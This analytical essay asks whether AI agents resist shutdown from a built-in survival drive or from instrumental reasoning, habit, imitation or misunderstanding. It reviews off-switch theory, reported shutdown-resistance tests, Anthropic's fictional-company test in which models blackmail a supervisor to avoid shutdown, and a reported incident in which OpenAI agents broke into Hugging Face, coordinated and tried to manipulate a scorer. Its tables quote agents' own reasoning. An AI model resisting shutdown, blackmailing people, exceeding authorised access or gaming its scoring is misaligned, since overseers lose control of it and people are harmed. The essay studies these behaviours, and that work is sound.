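Here r is how steeply, on average, the person's chance of approving the plan rises with its true value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is best if the first term is larger, which requires the robot to be unsure enough and the person's decisions to depend closely enough on whether the plan is good. If the robot is certain of the plan's value, waiting is as good as acting only if the person never makes the wrong choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)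 extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be bad at telling good plans from bad ones. The loss in usefulness grows with the number of plans the robot can choose from. The game also has only one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of further information. If the robot could learn what people want in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn what they want, and then decide for itself.

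In this game, keeping the off switch is an instrumental goal, because the switch helps the robot do what the person wants. The robot will stop protecting the switch if its beliefs change enough, so this deference is less secure than a fixed guardrail. Its advantage is that nobody needs to list every way of avoiding a shutdown.

### Telling the two apart

A drive and an instrumental goal can produce the same behaviour for a while, but they respond differently to changes:

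| Change | Drive to stay on | Instrumental goal of staying on |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends | Remains | Disappears, unless another goal needs it |
| The agent learns that a shutdown won't affect the task | Remains | Disappears |
| The user replaces the goal | Remains | Depends on what the new goal needs |

A planner whose only objective is to deliver coffee should pass all three tests for an instrumental goal. It has no reason to stay switched on once the coffee arrives, or once it believes another robot will finish the job. The third test, changing the planner's goal, is more complicated because the planner may resist the change beforehand. After the change, it will protect itself only as far as the new goal requires.

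In LeCun's full design, by contrast, any reason to stay on that comes from a term in the intrinsic cost, such as hunger, would outlast each delivery. An instrumental goal could also become something like a drive in the design's fast mode. If the robot had planned its way around the switch so often that its policy module learned the detour, it would keep taking the detour after the task changed or someone disconnected the switch, until it trained on new plans. For practical purposes, the robot would have a standing tendency to protect itself, even though nobody built in a wish to survive.

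A system that only answers questions has little basis for an instrumental goal of staying on. If its training rewards only the accuracy of each answer, being switched off afterwards doesn't reduce that accuracy. Users can change what it answers, but that is different from choosing which future it brings about. Turner and Tadepalli consider a system that is retargetable only over its immediate actions less worrying, but also less useful. Drexler's point that instrumental convergence requires an agent acting on final goals also applies here. A program that turns the answers into actions could give the combined system that instrumental goal, but deleting the program would remove the goal.

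A homeostatic agent, such as the simulated animal in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, has real drives under all three tests. It needs food whatever its task, and learning that food is irrelevant to the task doesn't make it less hungry. But its drives regulate particular variables, such as blood sugar and temperature, and the theory has no separate term for staying alive. If such an agent avoids a predator because it predicts an injury that would upset its temperature, its caution is instrumental, even though it serves a drive. The same would be true of a robot with a set point for its battery. It might resist being unplugged whatever its task, and to stop this an engineer would have to change the battery term or convince the robot that someone would plug it back in.

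## What current AI agents show

Nobody wrote a survival drive into today's language-model agents. If one of them acts to stay switched on, the tendency must have come from somewhere else, and there are four main explanations:

- **Instrumental reasoning:** the agent works out that it can't finish its task if someone switches it off.
- **Imitation:** the agent learned from text by people who want to live, and from stories about computers that do, and it behaves like them.
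- **A habit of finishing:** training rewarded the agent for completing tasks, so it carries on to the end whether or not there is still a reason to.
- **Misunderstanding:** the user has asked for two things that conflict, and the agent guesses wrongly about which matters more.

These explanations predict different behaviour when the situation changes:

| Explanation | The task is already finished | The user says clearly that stopping comes first | The user changes or removes the goal |
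|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | No resistance | Less resistance, if the agent gives obedience enough weight | Resistance only if the new goal needs the agent running |
| Imitation | Resistance may continue | Some resistance may remain | Little change |
| Habit of finishing | No resistance | Some resistance may remain | Resistance during any task like those in training |
| Misunderstanding | No resistance | No resistance | Resistance only if the new request also seems to conflict with stopping |

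A real survival drive would show up in all three situations, though a stronger motive to obey could hide it.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known shutdown tests. Thorstad describes its study of 13 leading models in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it received a notice that its next request would switch it off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

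The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they added that Grok 4 should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, resistance fell to 67%. It fell to 2% only when they stated that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Misunderstanding could explain the results for GPT-5 and o3, but it is a poor explanation for Grok 4, because an instruction to stop even if this interferes with the task is hard to misunderstand. Thorstad urges caution because the study used one task, no harm was at stake, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. These are good reasons not to predict catastrophe from the study, but they don't explain Grok 4's behavior.

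A team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, looked into the causes with a similar test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, report how often the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, went along with the shutdown at once. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs:

| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the task, with no earlier warning | 7% |
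| The user had said that a notice might appear and that the model must comply | 84% |
| The user had said that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model would also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| No earlier warning, but the shutdown came after the task was finished | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the model's resistance because the team, unlike Palisade, counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early or save the results. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations, in 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%, at least for that exact wording. The wording matters a lot, since Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well when the DeepMind team tried them.

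The models let themselves be switched off after finishing their tasks, which counts against a strong survival drive, because such a drive would make them resist even with nothing left to do. The result for the model facing replacement also counts against a strong survival drive, and it is hard to explain as imitation, since being wiped and replaced is the sort of threat that a computer in a story would resist.

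Misunderstanding and instrumental reasoning are harder to tell apart, because Gemini's written reasoning contains signs of both. In runs without a warning, it wondered in 33% of its failures to comply whether the notice was part of the challenge. There were fewer failures after a warning, but it wondered this in 89% of them. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might reasonably assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game. But in every failure after a warning, Gemini also wrote that it had to find a way to finish its task or at least keep its progress.

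Readers of the post disagreed about what this meant. One argued that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence all along, and that the clearer instruction had outweighed it. On this view, designers would have to keep adding instructions for each new kind of unwanted behaviour, and this reasoning would get stronger as developers trained models for longer tasks. A defender of the study replied that a goal a model takes from its instructions is much less dangerous than one it carries from task to task, because users who can set the goal in plain words can also tell the model that allowing shutdown comes first.

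The two sides agree about the behaviour but disagree about how long plain instructions will keep working. The experiment can't settle that, but it suggests that these models' reason to stay on was tied to the task and that they gave clear instructions more weight.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The strongest evidence for imitation comes from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. In Anthropic's best-known test, Claude had access to a fictional company's emails. From these it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

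Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports tests like this on 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 96% of the time, and four other well-known models also used it. The models described their actions as unethical but still carried them out.

In the original scenario, the models might have used blackmail to protect a task. But Anthropic also tested a version in which it gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement system shared their priorities. Most of the models still used blackmail. Some assumed that because they had been good for the company, shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted that the new system shared their priorities, and some went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical".

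This is the closest any of these tests comes to removing the goal, and the model still resisted. Imitation predicts that resistance, but simple instrumental reasoning does not, because the replacement would have carried on the same work. The scenario gives the model a threat to its existence and a secret about the person responsible, and fictional characters in that position usually use the secret. However, Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. A model that distrusts its replacement could still be reasoning instrumentally.

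Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero for misconduct on the test, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic wrote new training stories in which fictional AI characters face similar pressure, choose not to do harm and explain why. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also reports that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misconduct to about zero when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training it directly on cases like the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

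According to ice-ice-bear (2026), a personal blog, Anthropic considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded the original behaviour, or whether the model had picked it up from its initial training on text and later training had failed to remove it. Anthropic reportedly settled on the second explanation. The success of the new stories fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because good training might suppress a tendency wherever it came from. A score of zero is also weaker evidence if a model can recognise the test.

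The results support Drexler's view that developers can change creature-like behaviour, but they don't show that developers have dealt with misconduct in general. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe four further failures in leading models, none of which has survival as its obvious motive: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers.

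### What the Hugging Face agents were after

Some evidence comes from outside designed shutdown tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skill. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying records of what the agents had done and written. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

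Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back hidden text as proof. The task was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent".

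Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without using the flaw. An agent that wanted only the answer could have stopped there, but these agents had read a paper about the test and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they got the answer and fail anyone who had cheated. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that the agents then tried to understand and manipulate the scoring system (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). They hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

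OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Their belief that it was running one was still reasonable, because the test's public code includes the check, as a commenter pointed out on the online version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

The investigators had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list their motives. An agent could have several:

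| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the practice program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records of other attempts were the main motive for about 30. None of the seven motives is survival. The counts are rough because Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check them in detail and relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. They also couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

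The agents' handling of their own runs is more informative. Each agent had a limited computing budget, and its run ended when it submitted an answer or used up the budget. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. An agent with a survival drive should have tried to prolong its own run instead. Passing on the notes fits Bostrom's point that software has more reason to preserve its goal than to preserve itself.

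Other agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but might help other agents. One still had a very large budget but believed the scorer would fail it for having seen the answer improperly. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By contrast, an agent that was fairly confident of its answer cancelled a risky experiment minutes before submitting. It was about to end its run anyway, so it was protecting its result rather than trying to keep running.

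Instrumental reasoning predicts this pattern, since an agent that expects to fail whatever it does has nothing to gain by staying on. But these are only a few cases, and other agents had pressured some of the volunteers heavily. One volunteer wrote that its "gut" told it not to throw away its remaining budget, then apparently decided that it owed the others the experiment. That sounds more like imitation of a person with divided loyalties than a calculation about a score.

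Many agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Reasoning from the task alone doesn't explain this. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents, so the sharing may have been a trained habit.

### LeCun's reading of the incident

LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable".

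He is clearly right that the agents were supposed to be isolated in sandboxes and were not, but he is wrong about what people had asked for, at least if he meant the written instructions. These told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents understood this. One wrote that the user had authorised only the practice server and not Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it. A few agents refused to take part or limited what they did. Hardly any considered alerting a human, and Wijk and colleagues found none that tried.

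Misunderstanding therefore explains the incident badly. The agents misjudged how OpenAI would score them, but they knew what it wanted and acted against it.

LeCun's remark is more accurate if "asked" means what the test appeared to reward. The agents pursued a passing score and treated the instructions as something a scorer might enforce. If so, people gave them a bad objective, which LeCun would also call an engineering mistake. Geoffrey Hinton describes the problem similarly but is far more worried about it. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that the agents' main concern "is to achieve whatever goal you give them". He fears they may derive subgoals that make them want to get rid of people. Both men trace the danger to the pursuit of a goal that people supplied, and neither account needs a built-in will to survive. They disagree about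 whether engineers will keep such agents contained.

The incident may still have revealed something like a drive. If the agents seek high scores whatever their task, even against instructions, then training has given them a lasting preference that nobody wrote down, although it has little in common with hunger or fear. But the instructions in this test included a warning about failing, so the test can't show whether the preference is lasting.

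### Calculation or habit

Instrumental reasoning and a habit of finishing tasks are difficult to tell apart, because both make an agent resist shutdown during a task and stop resisting afterwards. A better test would copy the outcome devaluation experiments with rats by leaving the task unfinished but making it worthless, for instance by telling the agent that another system had already handed in the answers. An agent that reasons instrumentally should then accept the shutdown, while one with a strong habit should carry on. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's variations did not include this test, so Grok 4's resistance could have come from either instrumental reasoning or habit.

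Some agents gave up their runs when they expected to fail, which is evidence that they were calculating rather than following a built-in drive. On the other hand, OpenAI's name for the main model suggests unusual persistence, and agents with impossible tasks spent days looking for ways to pass. The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour. The investigators also said in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* that they hadn't examined the ends of the agents' runs, where a wish to keep going for its own sake would be easiest to see.

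Researchers could also change where the goal comes from. In most of these tests it came from the user's instructions, and a new instruction could override it. A reader of the DeepMind post suggested instilling the goal by fine-tuning instead. One of the researchers replied that he would expect stronger resistance then, and noted that models already resist instructions that conflict with trained tendencies, such as avoiding racist remarks. If he is right, the perfect compliance in the DeepMind test may be weak evidence about agents whose goals come from training.

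### From language models to planners

Researchers have run few comparable shutdown tests on planners like LeCun's, which have a world model and a separate cost module. Many current systems, such as V-JEPA 2, would pass such tests only because they can't foresee a shutdown.

The evidence for imitation applies least to planners that act from a world model. Such a planner might learn from videos that people run from danger, but that prediction would not make it run unless its objective favoured running. It could still imitate people if a language model set its goals, or if engineers trained its fast policy on human behaviour.

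A habit of finishing tasks could appear in that policy too, but it should not affect the machine while it is planning. Any misunderstanding would happen earlier, when something turns the user's request into a cost function. The planner would then pursue the wrong goal without showing the confusion Gemini expressed in its reasoning.

Instrumental reasoning carries over most directly, as Russell's coffee robot illustrates. The language models' good results offer little reassurance here, because one clear sentence worked only on models that had learned to follow instructions, and it would have no effect on a planner until someone built it into the planner's objective.

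Planners would, however, be easier to test. An experimenter could give a simulated robot a world model that includes its off switch. The experimenter could then finish the task, raise the penalty for avoiding shutdown, or replace the goal, and compare how the robot scores every plan after each change. The scores would directly show why the robot avoided the switch, provided it was planning and not running a learned policy, whereas the investigators at OpenAI had to infer motives from what the agents wrote.
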